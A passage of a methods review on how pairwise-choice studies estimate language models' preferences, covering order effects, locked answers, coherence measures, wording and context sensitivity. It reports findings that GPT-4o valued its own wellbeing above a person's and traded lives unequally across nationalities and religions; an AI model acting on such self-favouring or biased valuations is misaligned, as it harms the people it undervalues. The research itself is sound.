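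A model's answer can depend entirely on the order of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine language models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, and collected 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so its pooled rate for each value was exactly 50%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same value 93% of the time.

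Studies of this kind often summarise such rates in an index of how firmly a language model takes sides. Won and colleagues average 2 × |P − 0.5| over all dilemmas, where P is the pooled rate for one side. The score for each dilemma ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimous choices. The three lowest averages were 0.06 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.34 for Opus and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 5. A respondent that tossed a coin for each of the 40 answers would average about 0.13, because chance seldom produces a 20–20 split. DeepSeek's pooled answers were more even than coin tosses would be.

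The same three models had the most locked dilemmas, which Won and colleagues define as those where the same letter wins a majority in both orders. Choosing by coin toss would lock 33.9% of dilemmas. DeepSeek locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would explain, but Sonnet's nine could be chance. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986 with the index. Won and colleagues point out that this largely follows from how the index is calculated, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to it.

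Won and colleagues regard a lock as an invalid measurement because it reflects the position of the letter rather than the value behind it. Mazeika and colleagues would interpret the same result, 20 answers of "B" in each order, as neutrality. Most models also locked when the two portfolios were identical, which gives some support to the second interpretation. A model that locks may therefore still have considered the dilemma, though a pooled rate of 50% doesn't prove that it found the two sides equal. Won and colleagues recommend publishing the share of locked items alongside any such pooled index, which requires no new data if the researchers kept the two orders separate.

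### The indecision model

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana developed their indecision model for people who compare two stimuli, and it shows why forced choices leave this dispute open. A simplified version starts from the utility gap Δ between the first-listed option and the second, plus random noise. If the total, D, exceeds a threshold δ, the respondent chooses the first option. If D is below −δ, the respondent chooses the second. Between the thresholds the respondent is undecided and, when forced to answer, picks the first option with probability ξ:

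P(first) = P(D > δ) + ξ · P(−δ ≤ D ≤ δ)

The placeholder habit in Appendix G corresponds to ξ = 1 for a language model that favours the first slot. The formula then reduces to P(D > −δ), the probability that Δ + δ plus the noise is positive. This is the model with a constant position term κ, with κ = δ. A respondent who always says "A" when undecided and one who always adds δ to the utility of the option labelled "A" produce identical choice rates for every pair in both orders, so no number of forced choices can distinguish them.

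The equivalence no longer holds if the respondent follows the habit only some of the time. Suppose a respondent picks the first option 80% of the time when undecided, and the noise is small compared with δ. The rate stays near 80% across most of the undecided range, whichever option is slightly better. A constant position term that gives 80% at an exact tie instead predicts about 92% when the first option is better by 1 logit and 60% when it is worse by 1. A plateau in the choice rates would therefore be evidence of indecision. Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "often" favouring "A" on uncertain pairs, so its order-specific rates might show such a plateau.

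Even if the indecision model is correct, being undecided is not the same as being indifferent in utility theory's sense, because indifference is transitive. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $2,800 and a car, and also between $3,200 and the same car, it must be indifferent between $2,800 and $3,200. But it would presumably take the $3,200. So if both sums lock against the car, at most one of the locks can mark true indifference, and the 50–50 coding is exact for at most one sum and approximate for the rest.

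### Conflict without a tie

A respondent may also be undecided because two strong considerations point in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, represent a person as holding several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible decisions. They apply this to the trolley problem, in which someone must choose what to save from a runaway trolley. A person choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, because no priority gives much reason either way. The same person may have no settled answer when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers, because protecting family and saving the most people both give strong reasons.

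Flanigan and Si show that the usual random utility models, including Bradley–Terry, are a special case of their framework. In these models, all the reasons reduce to a single difference in score and indecision becomes noise, so a forced choice loses nothing by leaving indecision out. In the general case, the learned weights depend on what people do when they cannot decide.

Suppose someone repeatedly has to choose between saving their mother and saving 5, 50 or 500 strangers, and the researchers fit one weight for family and another for the number of lives. If the person always saves the larger group, the fit will assign little weight to family, although the person was torn each time. If they always pick the first option and the researchers average over both orders, the mother will be chosen 50% of the time in every conflict. Because that rate is the same for 5 strangers as for 500, the fit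 will give too little weight to the number of lives. Random answers produce the same pooled rates and the same error. If the mother always comes first and the researchers don't swap the order, always picking the first option looks like unlimited devotion to family.

Flanigan and Si simulated respondents who resolved indecision in ways the learning algorithm did not account for. Some followed a fixed ranking of priorities, some had a bias, and some answered at random. The learned preferences became much less accurate on some measures and only slightly less accurate on others. The simulated respondents represent people, so the size of these losses may not carry over to language models. The distinction between indifference and unresolved conflict still matters for *Utility Engineering*, because coherent preferences must be complete. Completeness allows indifference but not unresolved conflict,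 and the 50–50 coding treats a lock as a tie whichever of the two it reflects.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Mazeika and colleagues tested only three amounts of money against the car. Testing more closely spaced amounts and asking a few extra questions would distinguish explanations that the original answers cannot. The table lists the predictions for an exact tie at $3,000, a small preference with a constant position term, and a conflict between unlike goods.

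| Observation | Exact tie | Small preference, constant position term | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that lock against the car | Only $3,000 | Every sum within κ of the car's utility | Possibly a wide range |
| $3,100 against the car | $3,100 wins in both orders | The lock continues unless $3,000 was near the upper edge | The lock usually continues |
| $3,500 against $3,000 | $3,500 wins in both orders | $3,500 wins in both orders only if the gap exceeds κ | $3,500 wins in both orders |
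| "Equal" as a third answer | Chosen | Rarely chosen | Rarely chosen if "cannot decide" is also available |

The question with $3,100 uses philosophers' small-improvement argument. If two things are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one should make it the better choice, so if the choice stays unsettled after the improvement, they were not exactly equal. This test can rule out a tie, but it cannot distinguish a position habit from a conflict.

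Comparing two sums of money can help test whether a constant position term, κ, explains why the car locks. If $3,500 beats $3,000 in both orders, the utility gap between the two sums must be larger than κ. With logarithmic utility for money, a constant κ could then make the car lock only against sums in a range whose top is less than 1.36 times its bottom. It could not explain locks against both $2,500 and $4,000. For those, the language model would have to find a car and money harder to compare than two sums of money. The portfolio results hint at this, since no choices locked when one option was better on every count, but some did when return had to compensate for risk. However, preferences were also stronger when one option was better on every count, which could explain the difference by itself.

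Another possible test is to let the model reason before it answers, but the evidence so far conflicts. Won and colleagues retested their three lowest-scoring models under different access conditions. Opus's share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% in Anthropic's command-line client to 39% through the company's API, and then to 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's share fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning, and its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63. If the locks had reflected stable indifference, the models should have remained neutral.

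Opus's index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers switched from the client to the programming interface, with reasoning off in both. Enabling reasoning then left the index almost unchanged, at 0.64. The dilemmas were the same throughout, so much of the apparent neutrality depended on how the researchers accessed the model. A defender of Appendix G could argue that reasoning created preferences that did not exist before, and Won and colleagues decline to call the later readings the models' true values. But that argument does not explain Opus's first increase, which happened without reasoning.

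Buchanan and Foster obtained the opposite result when they asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.30 in favour of A to 1.14 in favour of B. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the expected return, which could account for part of the increase, but the position effect grew even relative to that response. For Llama, the first slot was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return before reasoning and 14 points after. Reasoning is therefore not a general remedy for locks, and a lock that remains after reasoning could still be a habit.

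The most direct test of indifference is to offer "equal" as an answer. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend giving human observers a third response because forced guesses mix what people perceive with how they guess. Their simulations also favoured that format. Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when one answer covers both conflict and indifference.

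Adding an option may change how a language model chooses between the original two. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on every count, the log-odds between the original two moved by at least 2.7 logits on average for Gemma 4 31B, but much less for Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who adds "equal" should therefore rotate the positions of all three answers. They should also ask the new question about pairs with a clear favourite, to check that the extra answer doesn't change the odds between the other two.

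## Whether averaging over orders makes a model look more coherent

A locked pair enters the averaged data as a 50–50 split, whether the lock reflects indifference or hides a preference. This split affects both the utilities and the scores that researchers cite as evidence of coherence. Averaging raises some of these scores and lowers another.

### Five measures of coherence

Besides held-out accuracy, the cycle rate and average confidence (or decisiveness), studies of language models' preferences use the word "coherence" for at least two other quantities:

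- Strong stochastic transitivity concerns the rates themselves. If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z at least 80% of the time.
- Likelihood fit is the probability of the observed answers under the fitted model, so it depends on the predicted rates as well as the predicted winners.

Two fits can have the same accuracy but very different likelihoods. Suppose a language model chooses x over y 55% of the time. A fit that predicts 55% and a fit that predicts 95% both predict x as the more likely choice, so their accuracy is the same. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a fit assigns to each answer, is 0.69 for the 55% fit and 1.38 for the 95% fit.

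Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and the cycle rate to gauge transitivity. They caution that decisive preferences could still be arranged at random, so they also test whether a utility function predicts the choices.

### A hundred pairs, forty of them locked

Suppose a language model answers 100 pairs in both orders and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. On 60 pairs, it chooses by content, and its choices all fit a single ranking. On the other 40, which are the closest in utility, it answers "A" in both orders.

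A researcher might first score each of the 200 presentations separately. Utilities without a position term predict the same winner in both orders, so they are right on all 120 presentations of the pairs answered by content but on only one of the two presentations of each locked pair. Their accuracy cannot exceed 160 out of 200, or 80%.

After averaging, the 60 pairs answered by content still have clear winners, and the utilities predict them all. The 40 locked pairs are tied. If ties are dropped, the score is 60 out of 60, or 100%. If each tie gets half credit, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The language model's answers are identical in every case, so the jump to 100% comes entirely from dropping the ties. It would occur whether the model was indifferent on the 40 locked pairs or had a preference on every one.

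The other measures respond to averaging in different ways:

| Measure | Orders kept separate | Orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a position term | 80% at most | 100% if ties are dropped, 80% with half credit |
| Cycles | Possible | None |
| Decisiveness | 100% | 80% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Can fail | Holds |
| Log loss above that of a model that matches every rate exactly | 0.28 | 0 |

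Averaging over both orders lowers decisiveness, so the model looks less coherent on that measure. However, averaging also removes the cycles that locked answers can create. A locked answer favours whichever outcome came first. If researchers show each pair in only one order, three outcomes whose comparisons are all locked form a cycle in two of the eight possible arrangements. Averaging turns all three comparisons into ties, so there is no majority cycle.

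The misfit that averaging hides is clearest in the log loss. Without a position term, the best prediction for a locked answer is 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.69 on each locked answer, or 0.28 averaged over all answers. Once the researcher pools the orders, 50% matches the data exactly and the misfit disappears. A position term could also remove the misfit, but it would do so by predicting the individual answers.

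### How much the tie rule can matter

Appendix G of *Utility Engineering* cites better held-out prediction after averaging as evidence that locks express indifference. The size of the improvement depends on how ties are scored, and the coin-tossing baseline in the NeurIPS version narrows down which rule Mazeika and colleagues used. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 10–10 about 17.6% of the time, so the baseline would score about 41% if ties counted as errors and about 59% if they counted as correct. It scored 50.3%, which is consistent with dropping ties, giving them half credit or picking an arbitrary winner.

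The published figures also limit how much dropping ties could have raised GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 92.0%. Its average confidence was 90.3%. An exact tie contributes 50% to that average and no pair contributes more than 100%, so at most 19% of its pairs can be exact ties. If the accuracy figure leaves out that many ties, giving them half credit would lower it to about 84%, assuming the two averages describe similar pairs. Dropping ties could therefore have added up to eight percentage points, but it can't account for most of the difference between GPT-4o's accuracy and the 50% expected from random choice.

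Dropping ties is also unlikely to have produced the reported rise in accuracy with capability. If weaker models lock onto one answer position more often, dropping ties would raise their scores the most and make the trend look flatter than it is.

### Violations that averaging cannot create

A position effect can hide incoherence in averaged data, but a constant one cannot create violations of transitivity there. With a constant position term, the choice rate in each order rises with the utility gap, so the averaged rate does too. If x has higher utility than y and y has higher utility than z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps. The averaged rate for x over z is therefore at least as high as the other two rates, as strong stochastic transitivity requires. The compression of the utility scale does not affect this argument, because it changes the size of the rates but not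 their ranking.

A position advantage that varies from pair to pair can break the condition. Suppose the utility of x is 1 logit above that of y, and y is 1 logit above z. With no position effect on either pair, the model picks x over y and y over z 73% of the time. If the first slot has an advantage of 3 logits when the model compares x with z, the averaged rate for x over z is only 63%, even though their utility gap is 2. However much it varies, a position advantage added to a utility gap never changes the majority winner in balanced data, so it can't produce a majority cycle.

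### A test against random utility models in general

Chawla and colleagues looked for such violations in four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks asked factual questions about which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

Their statistic is the average amount by which the rate for x over z falls short of the larger of the other two rates, with zero for triples that meet the condition. Sampling noise produces some shortfall even for a perfectly coherent respondent, so they estimated how much to expect:

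1. They calculated each item's Borda count, its average win rate against all other items.
2. They fitted a curve that gives the win rate for any pair as a function of the difference in Borda counts. The curve can take any shape that never falls and passes through 50% at zero.
3. They simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data.
4. They counted how many simulated data sets had a shortfall at least as large as the real one.

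The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, so they rejected a single utility scale. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This cycle is inconsistent with any single ranking, and a position advantage could not have created it in the averaged data.

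The averaged data combine four wordings as well as two orders, and each wording might produce a different ranking, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess over the simulated shortfall remained positive in all eight. The median excess across the eight ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. An excess of 0.092 means the average shortfall was about nine percentage points larger than noise would produce. The main text gives p < 0.01 for these tests and the caption of the detailed table gives p ≤ 0.05, though most of the p-values were 0.001, the lowest the simulations allow.

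These results are good evidence that wording isn't the whole explanation, but they don't rule out position. In each fixed-order condition, the item with the lower number in the researchers' list always takes the same slot. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3, the lower-numbered item always comes first, and the first slot has an advantage of 2. Item 1 then beats item 2 in 62% of answers, item 2 beats item 3 in 62%, and item 3 beats item 1 in 73%. The constant position advantage produces this cycle even though the utilities are coherent, and averaging over both orders removes it.

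The analysis of averaged data rules out a constant position term as the sole cause, and the analysis of separate conditions rules out differences between wordings. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would address both objections in one test.

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so even a clean violation would not refute it. The condition holds when all outcomes have the same noise distribution, but their model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts that x beats y 63% of the time, y beats z 92% of the time and x beats z 74% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity would require x to beat z at least 92% of the time. A majority cycle would be stronger evidence against the model, which always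 predicts that the outcome with the higher mean wins more often.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some probability of choosing at random. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

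The mixture doesn't explain every violation. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, although the excess shortfall within fixed conditions was 0.077, among the largest in the study. A strong position effect could produce cycles within each order but a single ranking once the orders are pooled. The coin-toss term could hide part of such an effect, because a model that answers by position on a random share of prompts has the same pooled rates as one that tosses a coin on them.

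The factual tasks also show that several rankings need not mean several sets of values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population, while the dominant one placed it 41st. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% across the data set. Because population is a matter of fact, this inconsistency is confusion about Denver's size.

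### Outcomes on a graded ladder

Testing a fixed set of outcomes doesn't show whether preferences respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the ladders, and GPT-5.5 and human reviewers checked them. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

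Each version was then compared with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder. The researchers collected ten answers in each order at temperature 0 and pooled them. Every combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. This follows from strong stochastic transitivity, which implies that if a model chooses version 5 over version 4, version 5 should win at least as often as version 4 against any third outcome.

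When models compared two versions on the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When the versions were compared with outside statements, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had only pretraining, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues could still predict the same choices well with a logistic regression on the version's place on the ladder and the identity of the outside statement. Its mean AUC on held-out pairs was 0.918, where AUC is the probability that a fit scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Shuffling the places on the ladder lowered the mean AUC to 0.664. A model's choices can therefore be predictable even when they often violate the order found in its direct comparisons.

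The results also complicate the claim that coherence grows with capability. Without reasoning, the share of curves that never fell was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 nano, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these shares to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is severe because a single small dip is enough to fail a curve. Suppose a coherent model's true win rates were 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. With twenty independent answers at each step, the observed curve would still dip at least once about 60% of the time by chance. Answers at temperature 0 vary much less, so noise should explain fewer of the failures in this study. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions, which would also cause dips even if the model were coherent.

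Order averaging makes the test too lenient in another way. A model that always answers "A" has a pooled win rate of 50% at all seven steps. Because the rate never falls, the model passes on every curve and scores 100%.

Flat curves may have affected the published ranking. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curve is notably flat. In a separate test, only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning and 63.5% without showed a significant trend, compared with 87.4% for GLM-4.5 Base. The GLM-4.5 Base score of 10.1% is hard to compare with the others because the researchers used the model's log-probabilities instead of sampled answers. Its rates would therefore rarely be exactly equal, and even a tiny dip counts as a failure. The share of locked answers at each step would show how many curves passed because the model was responding to position.

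### What high accuracy leaves open

Utility fits for newer models still achieve high accuracy under the original procedure. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models and four sets of outcomes. Three sets described lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or nationality, and the fourth contained political policies. They presented each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and counted an unusable reply as half a vote for each option. Mean held-out accuracy over the 28 fits was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889.

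These figures are compatible with a fairly coarse ranking. A respondent might sort outcomes into nine equal groups, always prefer a higher group to a lower one, and choose at random within a group because it has no preference there. About one random pair in nine falls within a group, and the fit predicts half of those answers correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 94%.

Some of the accuracy also comes from ranking outcomes by number. The outcomes involving lives varied in the number of people saved, up to 1,000 of a given religion, as well as in kind, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number. Mean accuracy was highest for religions, at 0.986, and lowest for policies, at 0.921, which had no numbers to compare.

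The choice of fitting pairs matters for a related reason. Zhou and Ackerman held out a fixed 5% of pairs and chose the fitting pairs adaptively from the rest, much as Mazeika and colleagues do. Suppose utilities are spread evenly over a range, and a model locks whenever two outcomes differ by less than a tenth of that range. It would lock on 19% of random pairs but on all of the closest 10% of pairs, which differ by less than about a twentieth of the range.

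A test on random pairs would then give at most 90.5% if ties get half credit, or 100% if ties are excluded. A test on the closest pairs would give 50% with half credit and no score if ties are excluded. Real selection is less clean because it relies on estimated utilities and favours outcomes that have appeared less often. But held-out accuracy on random pairs still mainly describes comparisons between outcomes that are far apart in utility, where position matters least. If a model answers close pairs by content, selecting them is efficient because they settle the details of the ranking. Reporting accuracy separately for small and large utility gaps would show whether the model answers close pairs by content or by position.

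A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own utilities. Three language models then judged the texts without seeing the incentive.

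Entries written for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger utility gaps did not raise the win rate. The judges could detect better work, since entries written after direct exhortations to make an effort beat those written with the standard prompt 76.8% of the time.

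The models don't seem to have ignored the sponsor altogether. When success would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written from a prompt with no outcome. This suggests that text about consequences can affect the writing, although safety training might produce this result without any general link between utility and effort. The experiment shows that a model's choices between outcomes can be highly predictable even if it doesn't work harder for the ones it chooses, but it doesn't show that the fitted rankings are wrong.

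### Testing the fit formally

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the utilities reproduce the choice rates to within sampling noise, whereas held-out accuracy measures only whether they predict the right winner. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops such a test for models in which the rate of choosing i over j is F(w(i) − w(j)), where w is utility and F is a known curve. Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model both have this form.

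The test divides the answers for each pair into two halves and fits the utilities to one half. With k answers in the other half, of which i wins Z, it calculates

T = Σ [ Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F · Z/k ]

where F is the fitted rate for that pair and the sum runs over all pairs. If p is the true rate, the first term has an expected value of p², so each bracket has an expected value of (p − F)². Using (Z/k)² instead would count sampling noise as misfit. To set a threshold, Makur and Singh simulate many data sets from the model with random utilities and take the value of T that only 5% of them exceed.

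When every pair is compared, the smallest departure the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of outcomes and k is the number of answers per pair, so quadrupling the answers per pair halves the smallest detectable departure.

The method treats "i vs. j" and "j vs. i" as separate comparisons, so order effects count as misfit. Suppose two outcomes have equal utility and the first slot has an advantage of 2. The first-listed outcome wins 88% of the time in each order, but the model predicts 50%. Together, the two comparisons add about 0.29 to the expected value of T, but they add nothing if the researcher pools the orders before testing. Running the test both ways would show how much of the misfit depends on order.

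Makur and Singh applied the test to a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots through pairwise comparisons, and kept track of which response came first. About 10% of random splits of the data gave a statistic above the threshold with small groups of chatbots, and about 60% did with 21 chatbots. We can't tell from the statistic alone whether order effects, cycles or something else caused the misfit.

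Applying the test to *Utility Engineering* would require two changes. The test assumes a single noise distribution, so the simulations would need a separate variance for each outcome. Its guarantees also require researchers to choose the pairs without looking at the answers, but adaptive selection uses earlier answers to choose later pairs. A random sample of pairs, with several answers in each order, would meet this requirement.

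### A minimum set of results to report

Published utilities should come with at least four results:

- Fit by order: the accuracy and log loss for individual presentations, alongside the figures for the averaged data. In the example of 100 pairs, this would reveal the 80% behind the 100%.
- Lock share: the figure that Won and colleagues also recommend publishing, broken down by the size of the utility gap.
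- Tie rule: whether the accuracy score drops exact ties, gives them half credit or assigns a winner, and how many ties there were.
- Null baselines: the scores of a simulated respondent that tosses a coin and of one that always answers "A". The respondent that always answers "A" shows which measures reward a lock. After averaging, its decisiveness is 50%, but it has no majority cycles and passes every ladder.

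## Wording, labels and context, which swapping does not cancel

Two outcomes can appear in only two orders, so researchers can use both and weight them equally. They cannot do the same with wording, because nobody can list every way of asking which outcome a language model prefers, and the effects of different phrasings may not cancel out.

An average over wordings therefore depends on which wordings the researchers picked. Suppose three reasonable phrasings give utility gaps between x and y of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.4. Averaging the first two favours x by 0.5, while averaging the first and third favours y by 0.1. Even with unlimited answers to each phrasing, an average over four phrasings drawn at random has a standard error of 0.3 if the gap's standard deviation across the pool of phrasings is 0.6. A noise term absorbs this variation only if it acts as independent, unbiased noise in every answer.

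### Robustness checks on two models

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini under five kinds of variation:

- Language: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- Syntax: different capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors.
- Question: phrasings such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?"
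- Labels: pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, or X and Y in place of A and B.
- Context: long logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, ahead of the question.

They report high Pearson correlations between the fitted means for every pair of variants of the same kind. They also followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a software log. The trend lines for GPT-4o mini had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they consider minimal. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest amounts to a change of about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

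These results are good evidence that the broad ranking of outcomes doesn't come from one particular phrasing. But the researchers' baseline of random utilities is easy to beat, because unrelated sets of numbers correlate at about zero. Another of their experiments gives a more useful comparison. When a model answered as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, so evidently even two different people's values can correlate that highly.

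A distortion common to all the variants would raise the correlations instead of lowering them. The checks changed the language, layout or setting of the question, but every variant was a request for a preference between two outcomes from the same list. If a model misunderstands that request in the same way every time, the correlations will be very high.

Changes of scale also don't affect correlations. If one phrasing halved every utility gap, the correlation with the original utilities would be 1, but under a Bradley–Terry model a choice rate of 88% would fall to 73%.

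Changing the utilities of a few outcomes also barely lowers the correlation. If 500 outcomes have utilities with a standard deviation of 1 and a new wording adds 0.25 to ten of them, the correlation between the old and new utilities stays above 0.999. The overall ranking hardly changes, but the shift matters a great deal to anyone comparing those ten outcomes with the rest.

The label check is weaker than it looks. If the researchers pooled both orders under each pair of labels, as they do in their main procedure, any advantage of "Red" over "Blue" cancelled within the pair. Swapping doesn't cancel the effect of a name in the outcome's description, because the name moves with the outcome. A reader reran part of the study with GPT-4o mini, comparing years of healthy life for three recipients. The model valued them most for "you", much less for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)",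 and less again for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". The published finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American relies on the wording "you".

### The same choices inside a writing task

The software logs were unrelated to the choices that followed them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead made the choice part of a task. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to pick one of two options to complete it. One line before the options named the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it, using up to 768 tokens before it answered. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question.

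The researchers tested five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes in six domains, including money, animals, human lives and the model's own continued operation. Each model compared every pair ten times in each order and each context, for a total of 122,500 answers. They then fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context.

The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with rank correlations averaging 0.96, in line with the earlier robustness checks. Rankings within domains were less stable. For human lives, which covered deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. For world events such as nuclear war, the same average was 0.92. About 61% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts.

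Context changed ranks by a similar amount in Claude and Llama 8B, an average of 2.6 and 2.7 places. Trhlik and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude as the most context-sensitive model and Llama 8B as the least, because 33% of Claude's rank comparisons differed significantly and only 12% of Llama's did. Shifts of the same size are easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently, so these percentages partly measure each model's consistency.

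In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and on two more objective questions, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. They tested whether each pair of contexts produced different choices, and found a significant difference in 37% of tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, which also had a rate of 37%, they repeated the experiment with paraphrases and different temperatures. Paraphrasing gave significant differences in 3 of 30 tests, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance at the 5% level. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, compared with about 7.5 expected by chance. Context affected the choices more than either, at least for this model when comparing countries.

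The objective questions are a useful control, because life expectancy in Peru doesn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a Reddit post. Yet context changed the choices in 31% of tests on those questions, compared with 40% on matters of taste, so some of the effect can't be a change of values. The shifts were larger on matters of taste, where the gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries moved by 1.9 places across contexts, compared with 0.4 for the objective questions.

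Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further toward the Global South in the video script and further toward the Global North in the neutral condition. Noise wouldn't push every model the same way. The result also counts against treating a bare question as the true measurement and every other context as a disturbance, because a bare question is itself a context, and a rare one when people use these systems for work.

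### Descriptions that change a price

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 choices between two hotel rooms. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, access to the hotel's club and the use of a smartphone. The researchers fitted a logit model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a room's utility. A feature's value in money is then the rise in price that would exactly offset it:

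willingness to pay = −β(feature) / β(price)

Each β is the amount by which one unit of that feature, or one extra Hong Kong dollar, changes the room's utility.

In this model, Llama's willingness to pay for club access was HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier survey. The prompt described the club at unusual length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers removed that description, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the value of the club fell by almost half for all three language models.

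They also tried the reverse and added beautiful boats, famous owners and sunsets to the description of the harbour view. The value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama, again averaged over both orders. Swapping the order of the rooms does not cancel this kind of shift, because the added details stay with the view in either order.

Wording changed the estimates even when the fit was good. Gemini's choices fitted the logit model best of the three, with a pseudo-R² of 0.92, where 0 means that the features predict nothing beyond a constant. Its estimates also changed least when the researchers paraphrased the scenarios, while some of Llama's turned negative. But the longer description nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the view.

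Reusens and colleagues treat these results as evidence of positive framing that hotels could exploit, but the experiment doesn't separate praise from information. A guest who learns that club access includes breakfast has a good reason to pay more for it, and even the mention of sunsets suggests an unobstructed view. Comparing short and long descriptions with the same content would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

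### How exchange rates magnify small shifts

A willingness to pay is an exchange rate between a feature and money. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates between lives from their logarithmic utility curves, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved. They exclude any group whose utilities fit the curve poorly. They conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also find that GPT-4o values lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They call these biases "morally concerning" and note that the model may deny them when asked directly.

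If two groups i and j have curves with the same slope a, the number of lives in group j that equal one life in group i is

exp( (b(i) − b(j)) / a )

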